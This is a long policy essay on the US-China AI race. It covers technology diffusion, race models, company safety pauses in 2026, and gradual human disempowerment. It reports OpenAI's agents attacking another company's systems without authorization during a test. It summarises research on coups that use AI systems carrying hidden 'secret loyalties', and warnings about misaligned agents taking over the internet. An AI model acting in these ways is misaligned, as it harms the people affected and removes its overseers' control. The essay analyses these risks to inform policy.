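In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gain economic power from a new general-purpose technology mainly by spreading it through many industries, and less by inventing it first. Spreading it takes decades and requires many ordinary engineers. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in the new chemical industry, but the United States spread machine tools and mechanical engineering skills more widely and became the leading economy. In the 1980s, Japan excelled at making electronics, but American businesses spread computers through more of the economy.

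CSET's *National Power After AI*, a 2021 report from a Georgetown University research centre, makes a similar argument by analogy with evolution. A technology that spreads widely changes the environment in which all states compete. States then gain or lose power depending on how well their populations, resources and institutions suit the new conditions, and how well they adapt.

Graylin applies the idea to China, where he says companies rarely try to have the best model and instead compete on price, quantity and speed with one that is good enough and cheap. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), China gives more weight to diffusion through its "AI Plus" strategy. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the United States as betting on frontier models while China makes narrower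 investments in manufacturing and consumer products.

The United States ranks 24th in the world in AI adoption, at 28 percent, compared with 61 percent in Singapore, according to Stanford figures that The Cipher Brief cites. However, Singapore's high adoption rate has not made it an AI power. Ding has also argued that China is worse at spreading technologies than at inventing them, so someone can accept his theory and still expect the United States to benefit more than China.

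In 2022 China generated about 8,950 terawatt-hours of electricity, twice the American total of about 4,439, by SCSP's figures. Graylin writes that China now adds more generating capacity each year than the rest of the world combined and that it accounted for 54 percent of the world's industrial robot installations in 2024. The Chinese state also supports "embodied AI", the use of AI in machines such as robots and drones. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as both a commercial project and a route to AGI. If Weisiger is right that AI-controlled weapons would need constant replacement, these strengths could matter more in a long war than a few months' lead in AI models.

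The United States leads in the resources that AI development needs most directly, including a roughly fivefold lead in computing capacity. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* names hardware as the clearest American advantage and energy as China's "expanding edge". American private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in Stanford's latest count, summarised in Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance Report Finds* (2026). In the same count, the United States had 50 notable models and China had 30, compared with 40 and 15 a year earlier, so China has been catching up on this measure.

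China may also be pursuing both AGI and diffusion. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues that it is, because the state builds computing centres and funds research while companies apply the results. Even so, an article in the Chinese military's own newspaper, translated in *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI*, reports a common view that AI can only improve existing weapons and cannot bring about a true military revolution.

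### If AI speeds up its own adoption

Believers in a decisive advantage have a good reply to most of this. The historical delays occurred when people did the research, wrote the software and trained the users. If AI does those jobs, past rates of diffusion may be a poor guide. The IAPS analysis warns that a small initial lead could expand rapidly once one group automates AI research. Segal likewise thinks that self-improving AI and the huge costs of energy and computing could together leave middle powers permanently behind. RAND has modelled when an early economic lead would become self-reinforcing.

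AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* argues that a lead large enough for hegemony requires a breakthrough that the leader can defend. It considers such a breakthrough unlikely, partly because even many optimistic researchers have come to doubt a sudden take-off. The forecasts that Lifland and colleagues made in 2026 support the opposite view. Defending a breakthrough would still be very difficult, since a rival that stole or distilled the leader's best model would also gain a faster research workforce.

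AI would probably speed up some parts of adoption much more than others. It could rewrite old software, run simulated tests and draft certification documents in days. It would have more trouble building a factory, because robots still succeed at only about 12 percent of real-world tasks, according to Caixin Global's summary of the Stanford findings. A faster computer also wouldn't make a general trust a weapon or a legislature pay for it, although fear of losing a war might. The American lead in models therefore looks most dangerous to China in cyber operations, where the product is software, and least dangerous where the United States would have to manufacture millions of machines.

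### Evidence that would separate the two views

The gap between American and Chinese models, measured in ability as well as in months, would be better evidence than higher benchmark scores, which both sides expect. Once research speeds up, a steady lag in months means a wider gap in ability, so believers in a decisive advantage should expect the ability gap to grow several-fold as American companies automate their research. If the companies automate it and the gap hardly changes, the sceptics will have strong evidence that leads are hard to keep. Outsiders would need access to unreleased models to check this.

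Another test is how quickly militaries adopt AI. If the time from a model's release to its routine use in weapons falls from years to months, the sceptics lose one of their best arguments, at least for the state that achieves it. How long a new weapon keeps its advantage also matters. Sceptics expect competent enemies to keep finding countermeasures, as they have in Ukraine, while believers expect AI to produce new weapons faster than anyone can counter them. A sharp rise in what robots can do in factories would also support the believers, whose case for overwhelming force depends on rapid manufacture.

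Much of this evidence may come late. In Aschenbrenner's account, the decisive changes happen within a year or two of AI taking over AI research. If so, a gap that had stayed at a few months until then would be only weak evidence that it would stay that small afterwards.

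## The case that racing for this advantage makes the leader less safe

Critics can accept that superintelligence would give its first owner overwhelming military power and still oppose a race to build it, because that much power could endanger the country that created it. Katzke and Futerman (2024) make this argument in *The Manhattan Trap* against proposals for an American programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

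### How the reason for racing becomes a reason against it

Katzke and Futerman start from two premises held by advocates of racing. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome even a nuclear deterrent. They argue that this would require a sudden jump in military power, since rivals could match or disrupt a gradual rise. The second is that states understand what superintelligence could do and put their own survival first. A government unaware of the advantage would have no reason to race for it. Katzke and Futerman ask what else someone who accepts both premises should expect, but they don't defend the premises themselves.

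Anyone who believes that winning the AI race would give a state a decisive advantage should also expect a serious risk of war, because a rival about to lose its nuclear deterrent has a motive for a preventive attack. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid that risk. The first is that China doesn't grasp what superintelligence means, in which case there is no race to win. The second is that the United States hides its project, though its data centres and electricity use would probably reveal it. The third is that China expects to win, which would mean the race is so close that neither side can spare time for safety. Protecting the research from theft also raises the risk of war, since China would have more reason to attack if it couldn't erase the American lead by stealing the research.

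If the premises hold, loss of control is also more dangerous, because an AI system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would threaten the state that built it. Katzke and Futerman add that loss of control becomes more likely, since a sudden jump in ability leaves little time to develop new methods of control and a race draws researchers away from that work. This second argument is weaker, because a state with a long lead could develop its AI slowly and still stay ahead, although its rivals would then have longer to react.

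Finally, they warn that whoever controlled the system would have the same advantage over fellow citizens, so an American victory could end American democracy. To win safely, the United States would have to avoid all three dangers. Bauschard (2026) raises a similar objection to Amodei in *The Race to What?*, asking why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh industry, energy and alliances.

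The argument applies to a race for superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman think the United States could keep a general technological lead over China without such a race.

### Whether the dangers rule out racing

An example in *The Manhattan Trap* shows how a state could rationally race despite these dangers. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and puts its chance of keeping control at 90 percent. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. A government that considers those outcomes equally bad should go ahead, because building carries a 10 percent chance of disaster, compared with 20 percent for waiting.

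Modest changes to the example would make waiting the better choice. If building also carried a 15 percent chance of a ruinous war, the total chance of disaster would rise to about 24 percent, and waiting would be safer. Waiting would also be better if an agreement cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5 percent. It might be better, too, for a state that considers human extinction far worse than foreign rule. The physicist Arthur Compton took that view, saying it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk an atomic test destroying the atmosphere. Katzke and Futerman say their case doesn't require states to think this way.

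Instead, their case depends on mutual restraint. They think superintelligence presents a *trust dilemma*, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. In their example, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does.

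With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that its rival will do the same. If *p* is that chance, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), and the two are equal when *p* is 1/9. This is why they think even quite imperfect verification could support an agreement. But the threshold is low only because winning alone is worth just 2 points. If it were worth 9, a state would need to be more than 50 percent confident that its rival would hold back. If it were worth more than 10, racing would be better whatever the rival did.

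Someone like Aschenbrenner, who expects a careful winner to keep control of its AI and remain a democracy, has reason to put the figure above 10. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how likely a winner is to avoid war, loss of control and concentrated power. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express describes a similar result from another race model, by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute: the more a state expects to gain by winning, the less room there is for any agreement.

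States also need a way to detect cheating. Vaynman and Volpe argue that arms control works best when inspectors can distinguish military from civilian uses and when the technology is not deeply embedded in an economy. Katzke and Futerman cite this research and argue that a superintelligence project would meet both conditions, because it would need exceptionally large data centres that satellites could see. By 2026 this looked less certain, because companies were using their commercial models to speed up AI research and such a project might grow out of their ordinary business. The New Indian Express also points out that a data centre where a model is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes. Inspectors might therefore need access to the companies.

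### How a race can reduce safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a mathematical model to explain why teams might take large risks even if they all want to avoid a disaster. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.2 has an 80 percent chance of causing a disaster.

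A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. *Enmity* is how much a team minds another team's success. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at 0 a team doesn't care who wins.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, and both know that one is ahead by 0.2. The leader would like a safety level of 0.5, but the follower could then win with a safety level just under 0.3, which would give it nearly a 30 percent chance of success instead of none. The leader has to cut its own safety to stay in front, and the follower can respond again. The leader ends up winning at a safety level of 0.2, with an 80 percent chance of disaster. The cuts stop there because the follower could then win only by giving up all precautions and making disaster certain.

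If the leader had been ahead by 0.8, it could have kept its safety at 0.8, and the chance of disaster would have been 20 percent. In general, the leader's safety level is the gap divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Halving the enmity in the closer race would reduce the chance of disaster from 80 to 60 percent.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate what happens when teams know more or less about each other. If every team's capability is a random number between 0 and 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

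| | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In these examples, knowledge makes the race more dangerous or leaves the risk about the same. A leader that knows a rival is close behind also knows that it could lose the race by being cautious. A team that knows nothing might win without cutting safety, in which case cutting it would only add risk. But when capability matters little and enmity is low, teams that know everything about each other can be safer than teams that know only about themselves.

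Inspections would reveal how far each country had got, and this result seems to count against them for that reason. They could also confirm that a rival was keeping its safety precautions, which would remove a reason for a country to cut its own. The model does not include this second effect, because its teams learn only about capabilities and cannot make binding promises about safety.

The percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes that every precaution slows a team down, although some, such as training an AI system to follow instructions reliably, also make the system more useful. In the model, only one team can win, and teams have no chance to stop after a warning, though AI companies had several warnings in 2026.

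### What companies did in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents attacked another company's systems without authorization during a test. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on models it planned to release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold, while Meta was speeding up.

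Anthropic had already held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes him as saying that no particular incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable.

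These delays are evidence against the bleakest outcome of the race model, in which a leader with a close rival keeps cutting its precautions. The evidence is limited because each company decided for itself when it was safe to continue. Tech Trenches, a critic's blog, notes that outsiders can't confirm Anthropic's delay because they never saw the original training schedule. Smaller research projects also continued, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). At the doubled pace METR measured, Anthropic would still do more in the rest of the year than in the whole previous year, even if it had stopped all work for six weeks.

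There is some direct evidence that competition discourages caution. Before its stock market listing, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Jon Benton, one of two Anthropic employees who resigned in the late summer of 2026, said that AI companies were "underinvesting in safety", as Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the American government to support tools for slowing AI development internationally. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the statement says that every company and country faces pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories have experienced this pressure firsthand, but their statement does not measure how much safety work it has prevented.

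Investors, at least, did not punish Anthropic for the November delay. Its shares rose almost 16 percent on the day of the announcement, although some funds had to buy them because an index provider was adding them to its global indexes that day.

### Attempts to slow the race together

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed a way for companies to slow down together. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer because it was helping to build its successors. He feared that within six to 12 months, a group of agents as badly aligned as OpenAI's had been, but more capable, could take over the internet. He did not ask for a halt, but argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for safety research.

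His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported him within days, and OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too. This is how parties to a trust dilemma should behave once one of them has moved first. However, evaluators do not slow anyone down, so OpenAI gave up much less by making this promise than it would have by agreeing to limit its progress. Zvi Mowshowitz says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

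Antitrust law makes the second step harder. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts could treat a joint slowdown as an illegal agreement between competitors to restrict output or innovation. A lawsuit has already accused four AI companies of agreeing to slow the improvement of their products.

On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised to monitor their models, set up internal teams to oversee the controls, hire outside assessors and give the results to independent board committees. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* says these voluntary promises add little to what leading companies had already offered. It says more could come from a separate promise to meet regularly and agree on safety standards, which might protect the companies from antitrust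 claims. The accord does not limit the speed of development.

President Trump had already rejected a slowdown. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* attributes his refusal to a fear of losing ground to China. He said that "whoever wins AI, wins", and called claims about AI risk a "hoax". Racing is rational for someone who believes both statements, because together they imply that winning alone is worth a great deal and that restraint has little value.

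China's response was also unpromising. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony". Amodei wants the United States to slow its own progress while using export controls to hold China back, which makes his offer of restraint harder to trust. The two governments have at least taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

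By the end of November, Amodei was asking for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes mandatory risk assessments, testing and outside evaluators, along with "speed limits" to stop AI systems from taking over the whole process of building their successors. Hours later, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much more intelligent than people a superintelligence may become. Both proposals would bind competitors too, so neither company would have to slow down alone, but they could also protect two leading companies from newer ones.

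### Whether a lead buys time for safety

Advocates of an American lead reply that a lead makes caution possible. This is partly why Aschenbrenner wants one long enough to allow a pause. Amodei wants democracies to keep their lead as large as possible to give them "breathing room". The race model supports them on one point, since a leader that is far ahead can take more safety precautions without being overtaken than one with a rival close behind.

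But the gap between American companies may matter most for safety. Amodei says that only a few months usually separate them, and that their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds a period of six months to a year. If OpenAI is two months behind Anthropic, a ten-month lead over China will not by itself let Anthropic slow down. The companies would first have to agree among themselves or obey a law that binds them all, so the argument depends on Amodei's second step.

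Trying to gain a lead can also intensify the race. Amodei says Anthropic can set a better example when it is ahead, but acknowledges that its lead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz replies that a company could set a good example from second place.

The United States may have room for more caution than its leaders assume. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's, up from five times in May 2025. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China's lag would roughly double, to 13 or 14 months, if it could not learn from American work. If American companies kept new models private for longer, Chinese developers would have less to copy, and the true gap might not shrink. Limits on computing power or on automated research would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. A year earlier,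 Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* had also concluded that safety measures would affect the race too little to decide it.

Keeping a model private gives testers more time before the public can use it, but its developer can go on making it more capable, which adds to the danger from internal use. OpenAI's agents caused their most serious incident during an internal test, and a later release date would not have prevented it. The measures that would slow the growth of this danger would give up more of the lead than keeping the model private does.

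Companies have given up some of their lead for safety. The delay to Mythos lasted about four months, and six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China that Amodei describes. This is evidence for the reply, though it comes mostly from one company and outsiders can't fully check it. The American government has treated the same lead as a reason to keep going. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, said that because the United States was only six to nine months ahead, "every month counts".

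Some of the pressure to keep racing comes from companies that benefit from the race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology executives have used fear of China to argue against regulation since at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restrictions on facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones.

A lead gives a state time to slow down only if someone eventually decides that the lead is large enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes a trip to Washington on which several people told her that the United States should get further ahead so that it would be more comfortable slowing down. She asked how far ahead would be enough, and none of them had a clear answer.

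## The case that people lose influence whichever state leads

A government that never feels far enough ahead of its rivals has a lasting reason to replace people with faster, cheaper machines. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and their co-authors argue that this could end people's influence over their own societies even if no AI system sought power and no politician planned the result. They made the same case to machine-learning researchers in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, which says the main cause is that machines outcompete people in almost every role, from paid work and decision-making to art and companionship.

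### Why institutions have served people

People influence institutions openly when they vote or choose what to buy. They also have influence they rarely notice, because institutions need them to function. A company needs staff, so it must offer wages that people will accept. A government needs taxpayers and soldiers, so it has reasons to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues think AI will weaken both kinds of influence. Votes may count for less than they seem to if governments have respected them partly because they needed the voters.

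A company that keeps people in jobs that machines do better will lose customers to one that doesn't. As wages fall, people have less to spend, and companies earn more by serving other companies and the state. Managers who would rather keep their staff can't do so for long unless the law protects them.

A cultural movement that made its members sick or idle usually died out, because it depended on them to work and to spread its ideas. Once machines do the work and produce most of what people read and watch, harmful ideas could spread without that check. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, accepts this point in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* but rejects much of the rest of the argument.

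Today people often use one system to correct another, as when voters make governments regulate companies. Kulveit and colleagues worry that such corrections will fail if the economy, culture and the state all come to need people less at the same time. Citizens without wages can't pay for a campaign, and a government that depends on taxes from AI companies has a reason not to restrain them. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) illustrates this claim, but doesn't test it, by describing a hypothetical cascade of such failures up to 2049. In this scenario, investment moves away from the industries that serve people while politicians attend only to visible emergencies.

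Links between the systems could also work in people's favour. Voters who still had power over the state could use it to tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, which would keep them important as customers. The argument therefore needs a reason why the harmful loop would be stronger, and competition between states is the most plausible one.

### How a government comes to need its citizens less

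In the United States, individual income taxes and payroll taxes supply more than four fifths of federal revenue, so a government that ruined the workforce would soon run short of money. If taxes on wages supply 80 percent of a government's revenue, a general strike that halves those taxes costs the government 40 percent of its revenue. If AI companies later pay most of the taxes and wages supply only 10 percent, the same strike costs the government 5 percent, which it could easily borrow.

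*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares such a government to a *rentier state*, which lives on income from oil or another resource instead of taxes from its citizens. In an earlier version of the essay, Drago argued that education, salaries and unemployment benefits are investments that give a return because people work. Once AI does the work, he expects powerful organisations to stop making them. This is too strong as a general rule, since governments already pay for the care of people who will never work again. But those people and their relatives vote, so the example doesn't show how a government would treat people it had no reason to fear.

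A government also needs people to enforce its orders. Police officers and soldiers can refuse, desert or join the protesters, and a leader has to consider this before ordering them to shoot. Loyal drones and robots would free a dictator from this limit. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes this danger much as Aschenbrenner does. Even if an elected government never used such machines against its citizens, both sides would know that it could manage without the citizens' cooperation, and that would affect what each could demand of the other.

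Civil servants can also obstruct a government. A minister who wants to jail an opponent needs investigators, prosecutors and clerks to cooperate, and any of them might resign or talk to a journalist. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to turn to AI for advice on which laws to pass, help drafting them and even explanations of existing law. Elections could continue while citizens, and eventually their representatives, no longer understood what they were approving.

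None of this requires a government to dislike its people, because rivalry with other states supplies a respectable reason for each step:

- It lets AI companies grow with few restrictions because their taxes pay for defence.
- It automates its armed forces because machines react faster than soldiers and leave no grieving families.
- It shortens parliamentary scrutiny because its rival has no such delay.
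- It keeps its most important AI systems secret from foreign spies, which also prevents its own citizens from checking them.

An official who objects to any of these steps has to explain why the country should be slower or poorer than its enemy. Kulveit and colleagues add that competition puts those who hold back at a disadvantage. Two countries might start with AI economies of equal size. If one reinvests nearly everything and grows by 30 percent a year, while the other spends more on its citizens and grows by 24 percent, the first economy will be about 60 percent larger after ten years. If the first country turned that difference into military power, the second might have to reinvest as heavily or give in.

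The strength of this pressure is the least certain part of the argument. Davidson wants it weighed against leaders' own interest in staying in control and, after considering concrete cases, doubts it would be strong enough. Rivalry seems a greater threat to people's influence than to their living standards, because growth could make living standards easier to maintain. If a decent income for everyone costs 20 percent of national output today, it would cost only 2 percent in an economy ten times as large. People's say in decisions is harder to protect through growth, since a parliament that needs three weeks to debate a war would still need three weeks in a richer country.

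### What history suggests

David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, called liberal democracy a historical "aberration" in an interview with Robert Wiblin. He argues it emerged because states needed educated, free citizens to compete economically and militarily. If he is right, people should have gained rights when governments needed them most and should have the least power where governments can do without them.

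The extension of the vote partly fits this pattern. In 1918, after a war in which millions had served, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and to many women over 30, and the electorate grew from about 8 million to 21 million. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting men too young to vote and sending them to Vietnam. Campaigners had argued that anyone old enough to fight was old enough to vote.

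The need for soldiers seems to have helped people who were already demanding rights, but it was not enough to win those rights for them. Black Americans fought in both world wars, yet Southern states kept most of their Black citizens from voting until the 1960s. The German Empire conscripted its men, but the parliament they elected could not dismiss the chancellor. The Soviet Union raised one of the largest armies in history and gave its soldiers no real choice in elections. Mass war was not always necessary either, since New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without one.

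Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and the United States ended its draft in 1973, and neither country took the vote away from anyone as a result. This offers some reassurance that people can keep their political influence when states no longer need mass armies. However, both governments still needed the same people as workers and taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make it possible for a state to stop needing its citizens in every role at once, which has not yet happened in any democracy.

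States that live on resource revenue come closer to that situation. *When capital buys intelligence* contrasts Equatorial Guinea, where little of the oil money reaches ordinary citizens, with Norway, which invests its petroleum wealth in social services. The two countries differed before they had oil. Norway was an established democracy when companies found its first large field in 1969, whereas Equatorial Guinea's president seized power in 1979, before the oil boom of the 1990s. Resource money may help preserve whatever kind of government a country already has. If AI revenue has the same effect, democracies that still work well when it arrives would be more likely to survive.

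*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) draws a bleaker lesson from oil states, claiming that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is doubtful for Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent heavily on public jobs, healthcare and subsidies. Their citizens have been fairly comfortable, though they cannot vote their rulers out. When uprisings spread through the Arab world in 2011, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion in new spending. He did not depend on his subjects' taxes, but he presumably feared a revolt. A ruler with reliable robotic police would have less reason to spend money on his subjects.

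The evidence on oil is also disputed. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found no general tendency for resource income to produce dictatorship. The comparison with AI is imperfect, too. Oil states still need people to run their hospitals, ministries and security forces, and AI might replace many of those people. But a government can seize an oil field more easily than a technology that has spread among many owners.

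Soldiers who refused orders have sometimes brought down governments. In February 1917, troops in Petrograd fired on crowds one day and mutinied the next, and the tsar abdicated within the week. In August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. But when General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing in 1989, the Chinese government imprisoned him, and other commanders carried out the order.

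These cases show what a ruler would gain from a force that always obeyed. Automation need not produce such a force, since designers could build machines to reject unlawful orders more reliably than frightened conscripts do. Whether the machines did so would depend on who wrote their instructions and who could change them. An AI company can also refuse a government's demands, but the government can find another supplier or penalise the company, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed.

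### Drift and the deliberate seizure of power

When Aschenbrenner and Amodei warn about a ruler with a robot army, they mostly have deliberate abuse in mind. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a very small group, perhaps even one person, could use AI to seize power in an established democracy, and they identify three main ways to do it.

A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. He could then order an automated brigade to surround the parliament without needing thousands of people to go along with it. Someone at an AI company could also give its systems a *secret loyalty*, so that they appeared to follow the law while serving a hidden master. If those systems helped build later ones, the loyalty could spread into the armed forces. A small group might also keep the best AI for itself and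 gain a large advantage in strategy, hacking and weapons design.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that an enemy who hacked an automated army could take control of it as well as disable it. A state that automated its army to protect itself from a rival could therefore give that rival a new way to attack.

Gradual disempowerment and coups need different remedies. A coup has plotters who break the rules, and others can identify and resist them. Gradual disempowerment can be legal at every step, and the people who benefit may never have sought power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI systems to refuse to assist coups, developers to check their models for secret loyalties, and several people to share control over military AI. Those measures would do little to stop a parliament from lawfully automating the tax office, the courts and the army for fear of falling behind.

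Gradual automation can still make a coup easier, because a country that replaces its soldiers to keep up with a rival loses the people who might have refused to take part. Davidson considers coups the more serious danger, since they would concentrate power in fewer hands. He guesses that an extreme concentration of power and a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI are each about ten times more likely than everyone losing power even though people had worked out how to make AI do what they want. This estimate comes from notes he describes as "very rough".

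### How a state can win abroad while its people lose their say

In one scenario, the leading state automates its research, its arms industry and most of its armed forces, and gains what Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call subnuclear dominance. Its rivals give way in disputes over trade and territory. At home, elections take place on time, but the winning party chooses among options that AI systems have prepared, and few of its members could explain how those options differ. Most citizens live on a payment from the state. They can't stop a war by striking, because they don't make the weapons, and the government doesn't need them as soldiers.

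The state in this example is more powerful than any before it, but most of its people have less influence than their grandparents had. A small number of officials and company owners may still make real choices. Citizens of the defeated countries are even worse off, because they have no vote in the state that now decides much of their future.

A dominant state would no longer need to hurry and could safely give its citizens their influence back. But its leaders would have to do so voluntarily, because the citizens would have little left to withhold to force them. If no state won, the pressure to automate would continue. A reader of *The intelligence curse*, Drago and Laine's online essays, pictured states fighting one another with ever more dangerous AI and feeling little need to spare human bystanders. In the world wars, by contrast, governments had a strong practical reason to protect their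 own workers, who made the shells and aircraft.

Citizens might also welcome their loss of influence as it happens. A commenter on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* warns that the patriotic feeling behind an AI race with China is much easier to stir up than to control. The commenter thinks people close to AI development are partly deceiving themselves about how much control they have and about who belongs to the "we" they expect AI to serve.

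### Whether people could defend themselves with their own AI

Much of this would be less worrying if everyone had a capable AI system that was honest and acted in their interests. Davidson thinks such systems could represent citizens politically and warn leaders before they lost control. He also questions whether it is bad to hand decisions to AI, since people are often selfish and incompetent. An AI system that shared their goals might govern better and give them more of what they wanted.

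Kulveit and colleagues answer that a government's AI would probably serve the government as an institution, and its leaders could end up approving the AI's recommendations as a formality. If the AI instead obeyed one person, such as the president, it would turn a republic into something close to a personal dictatorship. Even a citizen's own assistant might accurately explain that he was losing his influence but refuse to help him force a change of government, because that would be illegal.

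Duvenaud adds in the interview with Wiblin that competition can cause people to lose influence even when their AI serves them perfectly. An honest assistant might tell a company director that replacing her staff will weaken everyone's influence in the long run, but it would also have to tell her that the company will fail if she keeps them and her competitors replace theirs.

Davidson thinks leaders could solve this problem by agreeing with one another. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, their leaders deal with each other repeatedly, and honest AI could help them reach agreements. Agreements to limit the pace of AI progressed slowly in 2026, which is a reason for caution, although the leaders involved did not yet have honest AI to help them. Leaders would also have to agree on how to divide the benefits of cooperation, and no division is obviously correct. Any agreement would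 protect the people who made it, so Davidson's objection is much stronger for presidents and chief executives than for ordinary citizens. He accepts that the same pressures could leave most people powerless without anyone planning it.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real conversations with chatbots for *situational disempowerment*, in which relying on AI distorts a person's picture of reality or leads them to value judgments that are not authentically their own. Following an AI system's advice does not by itself count as disempowerment. The paper suggests that disempowerment of individuals could contribute to a wider loss of human influence if teams of people and AI produced work that departed from human values but still outcompeted people working alone. This is a hypothesis, and the conversations cannot show whether citizens are losing influence over governments.

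### Whether owners and voters would keep control

Davidson finds a gap in the economic part of the argument. If machines do all the work and receive no wages, all income goes to the people who own capital, and they could have AI invest it for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50 percent and give the proceeds to people. Unemployment would make most people dependent on a small group of owners, but would not disempower humanity as a whole.

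Ownership is secure only while the state enforces it. A worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but someone who lives entirely on investments or a state payment has no other income if those stop. People without jobs would therefore need the government's protection more than workers do now, at a time when the government needed them less.

Formal control can also outlast real control. The British tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king does not decide how much it collects or how the money is spent. No British monarch has refused assent to a bill since 1708. The comparison only partly supports the expectation of a quiet drift, because English kings lost much of their power in open conflict. Parliament's army defeated Charles I, who was executed in 1649, and James II fled in 1688. People who hold real power may notice that they are losing it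 and fight back.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) gives a mathematical way to distinguish formal control from real control. It starts from the political scientist Robert Dahl's 1957 definition, which measures someone's power by how far they can change another person's behaviour. The model compares what happens under an AI adviser's influence with what would have happened without it, and measures the adviser's power with a "compliance share", ε. It also tracks which outcomes the person being advised can still guarantee. This captures *agenda control*, or power exercised by keeping options from being considered, which Bachrach and Baratz described in 1962.

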